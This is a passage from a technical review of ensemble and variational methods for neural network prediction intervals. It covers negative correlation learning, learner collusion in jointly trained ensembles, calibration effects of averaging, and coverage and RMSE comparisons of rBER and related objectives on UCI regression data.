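With λ = 1, each member corrects its own error, as in an ordinary ensemble. With λ = 0, all five predictions rise together and the gaps between them stay the same. With λ = −0.5, the highest prediction rises fastest and the set spreads out.

In their regression experiments, Futami and colleagues trained networks with a single hidden layer using the Adam optimiser, with 500 passes on data sets of fewer than 1,000 examples and 3,000 passes on larger ones. They took 0.95 as the ideal coverage. Changing λ hardly affected the RMSE but greatly affected coverage, interval width and likelihood, so cross-validation on squared error would be little help in choosing λ.

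### A bound on loss

Futami and colleagues also prove a PAC-Bayesian bound for the objective. With high probability over the draw of the training data, and for every q at once, the data term on new data is at most its value on the training data plus an allowance for overfitting. The allowance grows with the divergence of q from the prior and also includes a quantity that depends on the unknown data distribution.

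This does not guarantee coverage. The bound is an upper limit on the mean's error plus λ times the spread, but coverage requires a spread that is large enough for the error. If two approximations have the same mean predictions and the same divergence from the prior, the bound is lower for the one with less spread, even if its spread is zero. At λ = 0, the spread drops out of the bound.

The bound also applies only loosely to the algorithm. It assumes λ and v are fixed in advance, but the algorithm fits both to data. With a Gaussian prior, the divergence for a set of exact points is infinite, so the bound is infinite too.

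### Negative correlation learning

The error–spread identity gives another way to write the data term. Leaving out the factor 1/(2v²), it is

average squared error of the members − (1 − λ) V

In this form, rBER takes the ordinary ensemble training loss and subtracts a reward for disagreement. Apart from the noise scaling and the KL term, this is the objective of negative correlation learning, a 1990s method, with a penalty coefficient of 1 − λ.

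Liu and Yao (1999), in *Ensemble learning via negative correlation*, trained all members of an ensemble together and added to each member's error a penalty for agreeing with the others. The penalty for member m is its deviation from the mean times the sum of the other members' deviations. Deviations from a mean sum to zero, so this product equals −(fₘ − f̄)², and its average over the members is −V.

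Brown, Wyatt and Tiňo (2005), in *Managing Diversity in Regression Ensembles*, confirm that the two methods take the same gradient steps. The original derivation held f̄ constant while differentiating, then used an identity that fails if f̄ is constant. Brown and colleagues show that the derivation still gives exactly the gradient of the members' average error minus a multiple of V.

Liu and Yao, however, wanted ensembles that generalise well. They used disagreement to lower the error of the ensemble mean, and did not need the size of the disagreement to match that error. A companion paper, *Simultaneous training of negatively correlated neural networks in an ensemble* (1999), tested the approach on time-series prediction and credit card assessment.

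Negative correlation learning often lowered the error. Brown and colleagues predicted a chemical property of 6,912 compounds with 12 networks of six hidden units each. The mean squared error on test data was 0.587 with negative correlation learning, compared with 0.769 for independently trained networks and 0.601 for a Gaussian process. The penalty they chose on validation data corresponds to a λ of about 0.08. On the Boston housing data, though, bagging and boosting did significantly better than negative correlation learning.

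The gains were largest for big ensembles of very small networks and shrank as the networks grew. For modern networks, the gains may become losses. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, 2023) examined nearly 600 ensembles of neural network classifiers and found that encouraging disagreement often made high-capacity networks worse, while discouraging it was often harmless.

Brown and colleagues derived an upper limit of M/(M − 1) on the coefficient that rewards disagreement, which would allow λ to fall to −0.25 for five members. They considered a change to one output weight of one member, with everything else fixed. But if two members' predictions move by the same amount in opposite directions, the mean stays the same and only λV changes, so the objective falls without limit as soon as λ is negative. *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles* (2018) accordingly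 reports a proof that the weights diverge for any coefficient above 1.

### Disagreement that cancels out

Opposite movements are already a problem at λ = 0. If five members all predict 60 and then shift by −30, −10, 0, 10 and 30, their mean is still 60 and the data term of rBER(0) is unchanged, but V rises from 0 to 400. In effect, the M networks have become one large network that outputs the average of its M parts, and no part has to be a sensible prediction by itself.

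If the shifts are the same at every input, the mean remains as accurate as before. But the spread is 400 everywhere, however many training examples are nearby, so it carries no information about epistemic uncertainty. If the shifts vary with the input, training makes them cancel only at the training inputs, so the mean prediction may also be wrong elsewhere.

Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023), in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, call this "learner collusion". They trained ensembles of small networks on four regression data sets, with 5 to 20 members, and repeated each experiment ten times. In rBER's terms, they tried every λ from 1 down to 0 in steps of 0.1. They made three checks on the test data:

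- **Size of the spread.** V stayed fairly low for most values of λ and shot up as λ approached 0, often to well above the squared error of the mean prediction.
- **Constant shifts.** Subtracting each member's average deviation from the ensemble mean, which leaves the mean prediction as it was, typically removed about half of V at λ = 0.
- **Missing members.** They dropped 20%, 40% or 60% of the members at random. The error rose sharply for λ near 0, where members had been offsetting each other, and very little elsewhere.

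The targets that the members effectively train on explain the sudden rise in V. Jeffares and colleagues prove that the objective is equivalent to training each member separately on a target that overshoots the true one to compensate for the error of the mean. If the mean prediction is 60 days and the machine fails after 66, the effective target is 72 for λ = 0.25, about 87 for λ = 0.05 and 120 for λ = 0.01.

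Accuracy fell most clearly in image classification. On the ImageNet data, Jeffares and colleagues compared independent training with joint training, which minimises only the loss of the averaged prediction, for eight kinds of network. Independent training was more accurate for all eight, by between 4.2 percentage points (73.1% against 68.9%) and 13.6 (56.3% against 42.7%). On smaller image data sets, joint training also had a larger gap between training and test loss. The regression results were less uniform. On data about Facebook posts, V grew very large but the test error hardly changed.

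They also tried to prevent collusion by leaving out random members in each training batch, so that members could not consistently offset each other's shifts. The spread fell, but each member trained on less data and became weaker, which cancelled the benefit.

A small positive λ may still be useful, because collusion appeared mainly as λ approached 0, and ensembles of simple convolutional networks had their lowest test loss at intermediate values. But Futami and colleagues' main results use a λ of 0.05, which lies between the last two values that Jeffares and colleagues tried in regression, 0.1 and 0. V rises fastest in that range. Some of the extra width that rBER gives could therefore be constant shifts, and subtracting each member's average deviation would show how much.

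### Later challenges to the explanation

Two papers from late 2026 question whether collusion is the main reason that joint training fails. *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures* (Lin, Frazier and colleagues, 2026) studies the log loss of the averaged predictive density. This loss hardly corrects a member whose "responsibility", its share of the total density at the target, is tiny, as in the earlier example with predictions of 7, 10 and 13. A member that fits badly can therefore keep fitting badly indefinitely.

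Lin and colleagues jointly fine-tuned eight versions of a language model on multiple-choice questions. One version had a responsibility below 0.01 on 75% of 10,042 test questions. In a second model, pure joint training gave the worst joint loss of six settings, even on the training data. Collusion alone would not explain this, because colluding members should fit the training data well.

To remedy this, they mix in a small amount of the members' average loss. A weight of 0.1 lowered the joint loss on held-out data for all four language models they tested. In a logistic regression problem, 128 particles had not converged after ten million steps without the mixing. With a weight of 0.01, 32 particles converged in about 100,000 steps in every run.

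This weight has the same role as λ, but the reason for it does not apply to rBER. The squared error of the mean pushes every member's prediction equally, including those of badly fitting members, as the λ = 0 column of the table above shows. Collusion remains the more relevant danger for rBER.

Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, found a case in which joint training works. They trained a single network to decode speech from several brain recordings of the same sound or word. They averaged its outputs across the recordings, before conversion to probabilities, and trained on the loss of that average. This was the best method in six of seven settings. When identifying one of 39 speech sounds from 100 recordings, it reached a balanced accuracy of 64%, compared with 11% for a network trained on single recordings whose predictions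 were averaged afterwards.

They argue that this result casts doubt on the collusion explanation, but the doubt seems limited. All the recordings pass through the same network in no particular order, so it cannot give one recording a fixed upward shift and another a matching downward shift, which would be the easiest form of collusion.

### What fixes the size of the spread

When λ is small, the data only weakly constrain V, so its size depends on other parts of the procedure. For a Gaussian q with λ = 0, V stays at the prior's variance, as if there were no data. For exact points, the prior acts only through weight decay, which pulls the members together. In the unknown-constant example, weight decay is equivalent to adding v²/(NA) to λ, where A is the prior variance. This term is only 0.0001 when the noise variance is 0.1, the prior variance is 1 and there are 1,000 examples.

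So the best V for exact points in this example is zero for every λ from 0 to 1. A small λ only delays the collapse. Under plain gradient descent, and ignoring weight decay, the members' deviations shrink λ times as fast as the error of the mean. Suppose the members start with a standard deviation of 10 days. When the error of the mean has fallen to a thousandth of its starting value, the standard deviation is 0.01 days for λ = 1 and 7.1 days for λ = 0.05. When the error has fallen to a millionth, the standard deviation for λ = 0.05 is still 5.0 days. With a small λ, the width of the interval therefore depends on the random starting weights and on when training stops.

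Real networks are more complicated because Adam rescales the steps, and because an average of several different networks may fit the data better than any single one, in which case training favours keeping the members different. But the starting point still matters. Kobayashi, Vilimelis Aceituno and von Oswald (2022), in *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel*, identified two sources of randomness in the initial weights and found that both still affected V after training, even in ordinary ensembles. Removing part of this randomness changed the results significantly and improved the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

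A slow collapse also reduces the difference in V between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In an ordinary ensemble, training shrinks the initial disagreement where there are data and leaves much of it elsewhere, so V is larger in the gaps. If λ = 0.05 preserves most of the initial disagreement at the training inputs too, V is large everywhere.

The learned noise does not compensate for this. For given predictions, rBER is lowest when v² equals the average squared error of the mean plus λ times the average V. If the squared error is 36 and V is 4, then λ = 0.05 gives a v² of 36.2 and a total predictive variance of 40.2. With the same squared error and a V of 50, v² would be 38.5 and the total 88.5. Under the entropic loss with α = 1, by contrast, a larger V allows a smaller v².

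In rBER, only cross-validation compares the width of the intervals with errors on data that the members were not trained on. It tunes a single number, which can make the intervals wider or narrower overall but gives little control over where they are wide.

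## The view that the spread is often adequate, or that forcing it does harm

Every remedy so far assumes that the spread is too small. Some researchers doubt this, or doubt that training networks to disagree is a good way to widen the spread. Their evidence comes from linear models, image classifiers and a few regression experiments, and not all of it applies to prediction intervals.

### Too wide near the data, too narrow elsewhere

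Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that variational inference can overestimate the variance of predictions. The usual claim that it underestimates variance is about the weights. In the mean-field version they study, q is a Gaussian that treats all weights as independent, each with its own mean and variance.

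A linear model with two weights, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, shows why. Suppose the two inputs are equal in every training example. The data then determine the sum of the weights but leave their difference as uncertain as it was under the prior. Let the posterior variance be 0.01 in the direction where both weights rise together and 1, the same as the prior variance, in the direction where one rises as the other falls. The best mean-field q gives each weight a variance of 0.0198, the harmonic mean of the two, as the round Gaussian did earlier.

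This is far too small for a new input with x₁ = −x₂, where the exact variance of the prediction is 1 (for an input of length 1). But for an input with x₁ = x₂, like those in the training data, the exact variance is 0.01 and q's variance is almost twice as large.

The overestimate grows with the number of weights. Suppose the training inputs still lie along a single line, with all their components equal, and the posterior variance is 0.01 along that line and 1 in every other direction:

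| Weights | Variance under q | Ratio to exact, along the data | Ratio to exact, other directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0198 | 1.98 | 0.0198 |
| 100 | 0.503 | 50.3 | 0.503 |
| 1,024 | 0.912 | 91.2 | 0.912 |

With 1,024 weights, the interval for the function is about 9.5 times too wide along the data, and q's variance is almost back to the prior's. (This return to the prior requires the inputs' overall length to stay fixed as weights are added. If every added component is as large as the others, the ratio still grows, but each weight's variance stays the same.)

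In every row, the ratios average exactly 1 over all the directions. Odgers and colleagues prove that this holds for any Gaussian posterior, taken over its principal directions, so underestimates in some directions always come with overestimates in others. They also prove that, if the prior has the same variance A in every direction, q's predictive variance averaged over the training inputs is never below the exact one. The excess is

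v²/(NA) × (total posterior variance of the weights − total variance under q)

The more variance q loses in weight space, the more it adds at the training inputs.

To test this on curves, they fitted a model made of fixed bell-shaped functions. The exact posterior's predictions were very similar with 16 functions and with 1,024, but the mean-field interval was about right with 16 and far too wide with 1,024. On real regression data, with 500 functions, they looked for the multiplier on q's variances that best matched the exact predictions. It was below 1 for training inputs and similar test inputs, and often above 1 for test inputs outside the training range.

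The evidence from neural networks is thinner. Odgers and colleagues trained two networks on data from a sine curve, one with layers of 16 units and one with layers of 512. The larger network gave a much wider interval in the region containing the data. Without an exact posterior for comparison, the researchers could show that the interval grew with the network but not that it was too wide. They call this evidence preliminary.

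The individual members of a plain ensemble and individual SVGD particles have no width, so these results do not show that their spread is adequate. The results are more relevant to methods that give each member a simple Gaussian, such as Hoffmann and Elster's widened ensembles and Stein mixture inference. Those Gaussians could be too wide near the data for the same reason. With a mean-field q, lowering λ in rBER would further widen intervals that are already too wide near the data.

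### How averaging lowers confidence

A classifier gives each class a probability, and its confidence is the highest of these. It is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, found that averaging several classifiers can increase calibration error. Suppose three networks give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and "dog" is the only alternative. The third network predicts "dog" with confidence 0.7, so the members' average confidence is 0.83. The averaged prediction is "cat" with a confidence of only 0.7. An ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, but its accuracy is usually higher because some of their errors cancel out. Averaging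 therefore helps if the members are overconfident, but makes the ensemble underconfident if they are already calibrated.

Rahaman and Thiery tested both cases on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes. Single networks were right 70.8% of the time and ensembles 78.4%. When the members were overconfident, with a calibration error of 9.8%, the ensemble's error was 5.9%. When Rahaman and Thiery calibrated each member before combining them, the members' error fell to 2.1% but the ensemble's rose to 13.2%. The accuracies alone account for more than half of that 13.2%, because calibrated members have an average confidence of about 71%, so the ensemble's confidence is at most about 71%, while its accuracy is 78.4%.

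Mixup, a popular training technique, makes this more likely. It blends pairs of training images and their labels, so a network might learn from an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog. Networks trained this way tend to be underconfident on ordinary images, and averaging their predictions makes the underconfidence worse. With mixup and only 1,000 training images, single networks had a calibration error of 6.6% on noisy test images, compared with 15.1% for the ensemble.

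Ensemble intervals can also be too wide in regression. Suppose each member's learned noise variance matches its own squared error on new data. The squared error of the mean prediction is then V below the noise variance, by the error–spread identity, but the ensemble's predictive variance is V above it. In the machine example, with a noise variance of 55 and a V of 4, the mean's squared error would be 51 but the predictive variance 59, which makes the interval about 8% too wide. The members' noise estimates already include their errors about f, so adding V counts part of those errors twice. But if the members have overfitted and learned too small a noise variance, adding V makes up some of the shortfall.

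Blørstad, Mostein and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* that all their methods gave intervals that were too wide at every level of coverage on Californian house prices. A single network was better calibrated than an ensemble of ten. Both had an average predictive variance of 0.011, with prices scaled to run from 0 to 1, but the ensemble had a slightly lower squared error (about 0.0094 against 0.010). On a much smaller diabetes data set, the ensemble was better calibrated.

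### Too small compared with what?

Much of the evidence that the spread is too small comes from comparisons with a Bayesian posterior, usually under a simple Gaussian prior. If that prior is poor, the posterior's spread may be wrong. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out that deep ensembles usually outperform Bayesian networks with such priors, and suggest this may be because the ensembles in effect use a more flexible prior learned from the data.

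Their proof that ensembles are exactly Bayesian has two steps. First, they choose the prior that makes the training data most probable on average. The average likelihood cannot exceed the maximum, so this prior puts all its probability on weight settings that reach the maximum. Second, they apply Bayes' rule, which leaves the prior unchanged because these settings all have the same likelihood. If every member of an ensemble reaches the maximum, equal point masses on the members are therefore both an optimal prior and its posterior.

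This does not justify any particular spread. Suppose two weight settings fit the data equally well, and one predicts that a machine will fail after 50 days and the other after 70. A prior that gives the first setting probability p is optimal for every p, and V is p(1 − p) × 20², which ranges from 0 to 100. With p = 1, a single network with no spread is exactly Bayesian in the same sense. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many priors can be optimal and that their result does not identify the one with the best uncertainty. They also accept that these priors may be too strong, since they make Bayesian inference trivial.

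The equality also fails when losses differ only slightly. If the average log losses of two members differ by 0.01 over 1,000 training examples, one makes the data e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as the other. If the two had equal prior probabilities, the posterior would give the worse member almost no weight, but the ensemble still weights both equally.

The proof therefore gives another description of the ensemble's spread but doesn't justify it. The doubt about Gaussian priors doesn't depend on the proof, though. An ensemble with a narrower spread than HMC under such a prior may still have the right spread for its actual errors, but only new data can show whether it does.

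### Whether disagreement explains the benefits of ensembles

The members of a classifier ensemble disagree more on unfamiliar images, and many researchers have attributed ensembles' better uncertainty estimates to this disagreement. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* by splitting an ensemble's uncertainty into the members' average uncertainty and the variance between them. For example, if two members give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their uncertainties on the paper's scale are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The variance between them is 0.08, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.42.

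Abe and colleagues trained five-member ensembles of ten kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and three kinds on ImageNet, then tested them on familiar and unfamiliar images. The members disagreed more on unfamiliar images. But among images on which the individual members were equally uncertain, they disagreed almost as much on familiar images as on unfamiliar ones. The differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. Disagreement had risen because the individual members were less certain, so it added little information beyond that uncertainty about whether an image was unfamiliar.

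They also compared an ensemble of four networks with one larger network of similar accuracy. Both improved on a single small network for largely the same images. The correlation between their improvements was 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on unfamiliar ones. Someone who can train a larger classifier may therefore not need the ensemble.

These results do not show that the spread is adequate. In a separate test, exact Bayesian inference did give a higher variance on unfamiliar inputs, even after Abe and colleagues controlled for noise. They conclude that ensemble members are not true draws from a posterior, as critics of the ensemble's spread also believe.

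The results may not apply to regression either. Class probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so members that are all nearly certain of the same class must give almost the same probabilities. In regression, members can have small noise estimates and still make very different predictions.

### What happens when training rewards disagreement

Abe's 2023 study covered 574 ensembles of classifiers on four image data sets. Most had four members. Four different training terms either rewarded or penalised disagreement, at various strengths. The effect on accuracy depended on the size of the networks:

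| Networks | Change in training | Worse | No clear change | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | disagreement rewarded | 61% | 29% | 10% |
| Large | disagreement penalised | 26% | 50% | 24% |
| Small | disagreement rewarded | 14% | 8% | 78% |
| Small | disagreement penalised | 56% | 40% | 4% |

On ImageNet, an ordinary ensemble of three large networks classified 71.5% of test images correctly. The strongest reward for disagreement lowered this to 70.2%, while a mild penalty for disagreement gave 71.4%.

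Abe attributes the difference to confident, correct predictions. If all members give the right class a probability of 0.99, their predictions can differ more only if at least one member gives that class a lower probability. Large classifiers make many such predictions. The reward also had much of its effect on images that an ordinary ensemble would have classified correctly, because training cannot single out future mistakes.

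In regression, one member can predict too high and another too low without changing the mean, so disagreement need not reduce accuracy. Abe tested this by training large networks with squared error, and 12 of 16 ensembles improved when training rewarded disagreement. The test used only one of the four terms, and with squared error that term is equivalent to the data term of rBER with λ below 1. However, the targets were image classes coded as numbers, so this was regression in form only. Networks trained on real regression tasks can also satisfy such an objective through learner collusion.

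Futami and colleagues' regression networks are small, so the results for large classifiers are a poor guide to them. Defenders of regularised objectives can also reply that accuracy is the wrong test, because these objectives are meant to correct the width of the intervals, not to lower the RMSE. That reply is weaker for classifiers, where Abe found that rewarding disagreement also increased large networks' calibration error. Abe did not measure the coverage of regression intervals.

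### Whether a cheap ensemble keeps useful spread

If disagreement contributes little, members could share most of their weights. BatchEnsemble uses one weight matrix per layer for all members and gives each member its own short lists of numbers, which rescale the layer's inputs and outputs and shift the result. In a layer with 32 inputs and 32 outputs, an extra member adds 96 numbers instead of the 1,056 that a separate layer would need.

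Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how well BatchEnsemble works. Zamyatin and colleagues found that it was clearly worse than a deep ensemble on images, in both accuracy and uncertainty. Blørstad and colleagues, who discuss those results, found that it matched deep ensembles on tabular data and time series.

Their results on house prices show how much the members disagreed. In a second version of the test, they removed examples with extreme values of two important inputs from the training data and put them in the test set. The squared errors here come from rounded RMSEs:

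| Method | Spread | Noise variance | Squared error | Spread, shifted | Noise variance, shifted | Squared error, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.009 | 0.386 | 0.031 | 0.03 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.001 | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.073 | 0.038 | 0.03 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.176 | 0.050 | 0.29 |
| Single network | 0 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0 | 0.044 | 0.29 |

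In the ordinary test, each ensemble's spread was at most about a tenth of the noise variance. Their intervals would have been similar even if one method's spread had been useless, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether BatchEnsemble's members disagree enough.

The shifted test is more informative. The deep ensemble's spread was about five times BatchEnsemble's, but its squared error was about the same. The deep ensemble's total variance was 0.417, a standard deviation of 0.65 on prices that run from 0 to 1. A few extreme inputs may account for much of this average, but it shows that an ordinary ensemble, trained without any reward for disagreement, can be far too uncertain away from its training data. BatchEnsemble's smaller spread was closer to the actual error, although still too large. The single network was overconfident, with a squared error more than six times its predicted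 variance.

Blørstad and colleagues suggest that BatchEnsemble does worse on images because the convolutional networks usually used for them already reuse the same weights across the whole image, which leaves members less room to differ. In their ten-layer network, BatchEnsemble did significantly worse when members had their own parameters in fewer than eight layers. But they acknowledge that this cannot explain all of Zamyatin and colleagues' results, because BatchEnsemble also did poorly on handwritten digits with a non-convolutional network. Network size may also matter, since the networks for tabular data had only two hidden layers of 32 units each.

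## Whether regularised objectives improve coverage on regression benchmarks

In the 2017 test on the song data, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues built intervals from the networks' disagreement alone. The 80% intervals contained the true value for only 20% of the songs, and intervals at the other levels they checked, from 10% to 90%, were also consistently too narrow.

An 80% Gaussian interval extends 1.28 times the members' standard deviation either side of the prediction. If the errors are Gaussian and the members' spread is similar at every input, an interval with 20% coverage extends only 0.25 times the standard deviation of the actual errors. The members' standard deviation was therefore about a fifth of the RMSE, or 1.8 years compared with 8.9. At that ratio, a 95% interval would contain about 30% of the songs. Hoffmann and Elster measured 20.4% coverage for 95% intervals on the same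 data.

Training the networks to learn the noise largely corrected the coverage, but it also changed their accuracy. With five networks, the RMSE rose from 1.61 to 2.09 on the building energy data and fell from 2.78 to 1.58 on the yacht data. The test did not include any objective that changes the penalty on disagreement.

### Coverage and width on six data sets

Futami and colleagues made that comparison in 2022. They trained 20 networks at a time, each with one hidden layer, and repeated every experiment 20 times. They used standard data sets from the public UCI repository, where the targets are concrete strength, Boston house prices, wine quality scores, power plant output, yacht hull resistance, and the error of predicted protein structures.

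The table gives the coverage of the 95% intervals, with the normalised width in brackets. The α columns are for the entropic loss.

| Data | f-SVGD | VAR | rBER(0.05) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | PAC²_E | rBER(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.82 (0.13) | 0.87 (0.16) | 0.95 (0.25) | 0.97 (0.41) | 0.99 (0.46) | 0.97 (0.57) | 0.99 (0.50) |
| Boston | 0.63 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.14) | 0.92 (0.22) | 0.98 (0.51) | 0.99 (0.54) | 0.94 (0.40) | 0.97 (0.33) |
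| Wine | 0.79 (0.32) | 0.85 (0.39) | 0.95 (0.32) | 0.94 (0.54) | 0.95 (0.58) | 0.98 (1.06) | 0.99 (1.61) |
| Power | 0.43 (0.07) | 0.82 (0.15) | 0.96 (0.37) | 0.98 (0.45) | 0.99 (0.47) | 0.99 (0.57) | 0.99 (0.81) |
| Yacht | 0.92 (0.02) | 0.93 (0.04) | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.99 (0.16) | 1.00 (0.30) | 0.97 (0.07) | 0.96 (0.10) |
| Protein | 0.53 (0.24) | 0.83 (0.58) | 0.96 (0.86) | 0.99 (1.13) | 0.99 (1.12) | 0.98 (1.44) | 1.00 (5.04) |

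f-SVGD fell short of 0.95 on every data set, by 26 percentage points on average. VAR also fell short everywhere, by 11 points on average. rBER(0.05) was within about one point on every data set except Boston, where it was three points short. The other four methods mostly overshot.

Coverage alone makes rBER(0) look better than it is. On the protein data, its average interval was five times as wide as the whole range of test targets, so its 100% coverage is not evidence that the intervals are good. On the power data, rBER(0) covered only three percentage points more of the targets than rBER(0.05), but its intervals were more than twice as wide.

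Yacht is the only data set where the older methods had little coverage to gain. f-SVGD's coverage was already 0.92, and rBER(0.05) added two points by making the intervals four times as wide. Yacht has only 308 examples, so a test set of one tenth has 31 targets, and each target accounts for about three points of coverage.

Futami and colleagues recommend choosing λ by cross-validation, but the table uses 0.05 for all six data sets. If they picked this value after seeing test coverage, some of the agreement with 0.95 comes from that choice. The table also omits ordinary ensembles and rBER(1), which is standard variational inference, so it cannot show whether regularisation improves coverage over either. For Concrete and Wine, Futami and colleagues plotted results for a range of λ, and coverage was still too low at λ = 1.

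### Effects on accuracy

The RMSEs from the same experiments are:

| Data | f-SVGD | VAR | rBER(0.05) | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | PAC²_E | rBER(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 4.33 | 4.30 | 4.48 | 4.51 | 4.67 | 5.49 | 4.47 |
| Boston | 2.54 | 2.53 | 2.53 | 2.81 | 2.87 | 4.41 | 2.53 |
| Wine | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.02 | 0.64 |
| Power | 3.78 | 3.75 | 3.69 | 3.78 | 3.78 | 5.24 | 3.66 |
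| Yacht | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Protein | 3.98 | 3.92 | 3.85 | 4.05 | 3.97 | 7.96 | 3.83 |

(The original appendix table has the wrong headings on its last two columns, "BER(0.05)" and "f-SVGD". The main paper gives the same numbers for rBER(0) and rBER(0.05), so f-SVGD seems to appear twice with different results.)

On five of the six data sets, the RMSE of rBER(0.05) was within 4% of f-SVGD's. On Yacht it was 22% higher, but the results varied so much between repetitions that the difference was only about one standard error. rBER(0.05) therefore produced wider intervals with little loss of accuracy, although its log-likelihood was worse than f-SVGD's on all six data sets.

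In an earlier experiment with nearly the same set-up, Futami and colleagues (2021) trained 20 networks independently and obtained RMSEs of 5.19 on Concrete, 2.98 on Boston, 0.65 on Wine, 3.94 on Power, 0.86 on Yacht and 4.25 on Protein. The comparison is rough, but rBER(0.05) had a lower RMSE on all six datasets. Joint training with a small λ thus did not cause the loss of accuracy that Jeffares and colleagues saw in image classification, though learner collusion may still have widened the intervals.

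PAC²_E was much less accurate than f-SVGD on every data set except Yacht. In 2022, Futami and colleagues attributed this to its objective, which approximates the log loss of the averaged prediction instead of the squared error. But the entropic loss with α = 1 is exactly that log loss, and training with it gave an RMSE close to f-SVGD's on most data sets. On Boston, the RMSE was 2.87, compared with 4.41 for PAC²_E. The lower accuracy therefore more likely comes from PAC²_E's particular approximation, which rewards variance in the members' predicted densities.

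The protein result for PAC²_E is also doubtful. PAC²_E's RMSE was 7.96 in the 2022 paper but 4.17 in the 2021 paper, while f-SVGD's was 3.98 in both. PAC²_E's results on the other five data sets differ by less than 10% between the two papers.

### How far the penalty on spread explains the widths

If the mean prediction's squared error equals the noise variance on average, the small-spread formulas give the average amount by which each method penalises disagreement, relative to the usual penalty. f-SVGD has the full penalty because it uses the ordinary data term. VAR and the entropic loss with α = 0.5 have half the penalty, and rBER(0.05) has a twentieth. The entropic loss with α = 1, PAC²_E and rBER(0) have no penalty on average.

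This explains the broad pattern in interval widths. f-SVGD had the narrowest intervals on all six data sets, tied with rBER(0.05) on Wine. On most data sets, a method with no penalty had the widest intervals. Lowering λ from 0.05 to 0 widened rBER's intervals on all six.

The methods in between are not ordered by their penalties. VAR and the entropic loss with α = 0.5 have the same penalty for small spreads, but on Concrete their interval widths were 0.16 and 0.41. One likely reason is that VAR's reward for disagreement has a fixed maximum, while the entropic loss's does not. However, PAC²_E's reward also has a maximum, and its intervals were among the widest.

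The intervals for α = 0.5 were also wider than those for rBER(0.05) on every data set, even though the average penalty is ten times larger. The average does not show that the entropic loss rewards spread where errors are large, which rBER(0.05) never does. rBER's spread also depends on the starting weights and the number of training steps.

Raising α from 1 to 2 made little difference on most data sets, but it doubled the interval width on Yacht from 0.30 to 0.60. On Boston and Yacht, the two smallest data sets, the intervals were wider for α = 1 than for rBER(0). Overfitting a small data set could reverse this order, because small training errors make the entropic loss penalise disagreement.

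### Widths that do not fit the coverage

One way to judge the widths is to compare them with a band that extends 1.96 RMSEs either side of every prediction. If the errors were Gaussian, this band would contain 95% of the targets. The next table gives its width for rBER(0.05), calculated from the RMSEs above and the full range of each target.

| Data | Range of the target | Width of the constant band | Width of rBER(0.05) | Coverage of rBER(0.05) |
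|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 80.3 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| Boston | 45 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Wine | 5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.95 |
| Power | 75.5 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
| Yacht | 62.4 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| Protein | 21 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Futami and colleagues divided by the range of the test targets, which can be smaller than the full range. Their figures may therefore be slightly too large for this comparison, especially on Yacht.

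On Power, rBER(0.05)'s intervals were about twice as wide as the constant band, and their coverage was one percentage point higher. The average interval extended 14 megawatts either side of the prediction, while the RMSE was 3.7 megawatts. If every interval had been that wide and the errors had been Gaussian, practically no target would have fallen outside. But 4% did, so the intervals must have been too narrow at some inputs and much too wide at others, unless a few errors were extremely large. A network whose intervals adapt well to the input should need less width than the constant band.

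The Wine figure is odd in the opposite direction, because rBER(0.05) has a reported coverage of 0.95 with a width of only 0.32. The scores range from 3 to 8, so this width means about 0.8 points either side of the prediction. With an RMSE of 0.63, a constant interval of this width would contain about 80% of the targets, which is consistent with f-SVGD's coverage of 0.79 at the same width. For rBER(0.05) to reach 0.95, its intervals would have to be wider at the inputs where its errors are larger, but nothing similar happened on the other data sets. No other method in the comparison reached 0.94 on Wine with a width below 0.54.

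The width also varied much more between repetitions for rBER(0.05) than for the other methods, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average could be a misprint or the result of a few unusual runs. Either way, the Wine result is weak evidence that rBER gives higher coverage at the same width.

### Comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

In the 2021 comparison with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on one-dimensional data, Futami and colleagues found that f-SVGD and VAR gave wider bands than the narrow ones of SVGD, but narrower bands than the very wide one of PAC²_E. They judged this from plots, so there are no coverage figures.

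f-SVGD and VAR did well in this comparison but had the lowest coverage on the six UCI data sets. One possible reason is that the toy problem had one input and 50 networks, while the UCI problems had more inputs and only 20 networks. Another is that f-SVGD and VAR may approximate the posterior reasonably well on the UCI data too, but their intervals leave out the noise. It is also possible that the posterior itself gives poor intervals on real data. Neither paper by Futami and colleagues reports Hamiltonian Monte Carlo results on the UCI data, which would help to separate these explanations.

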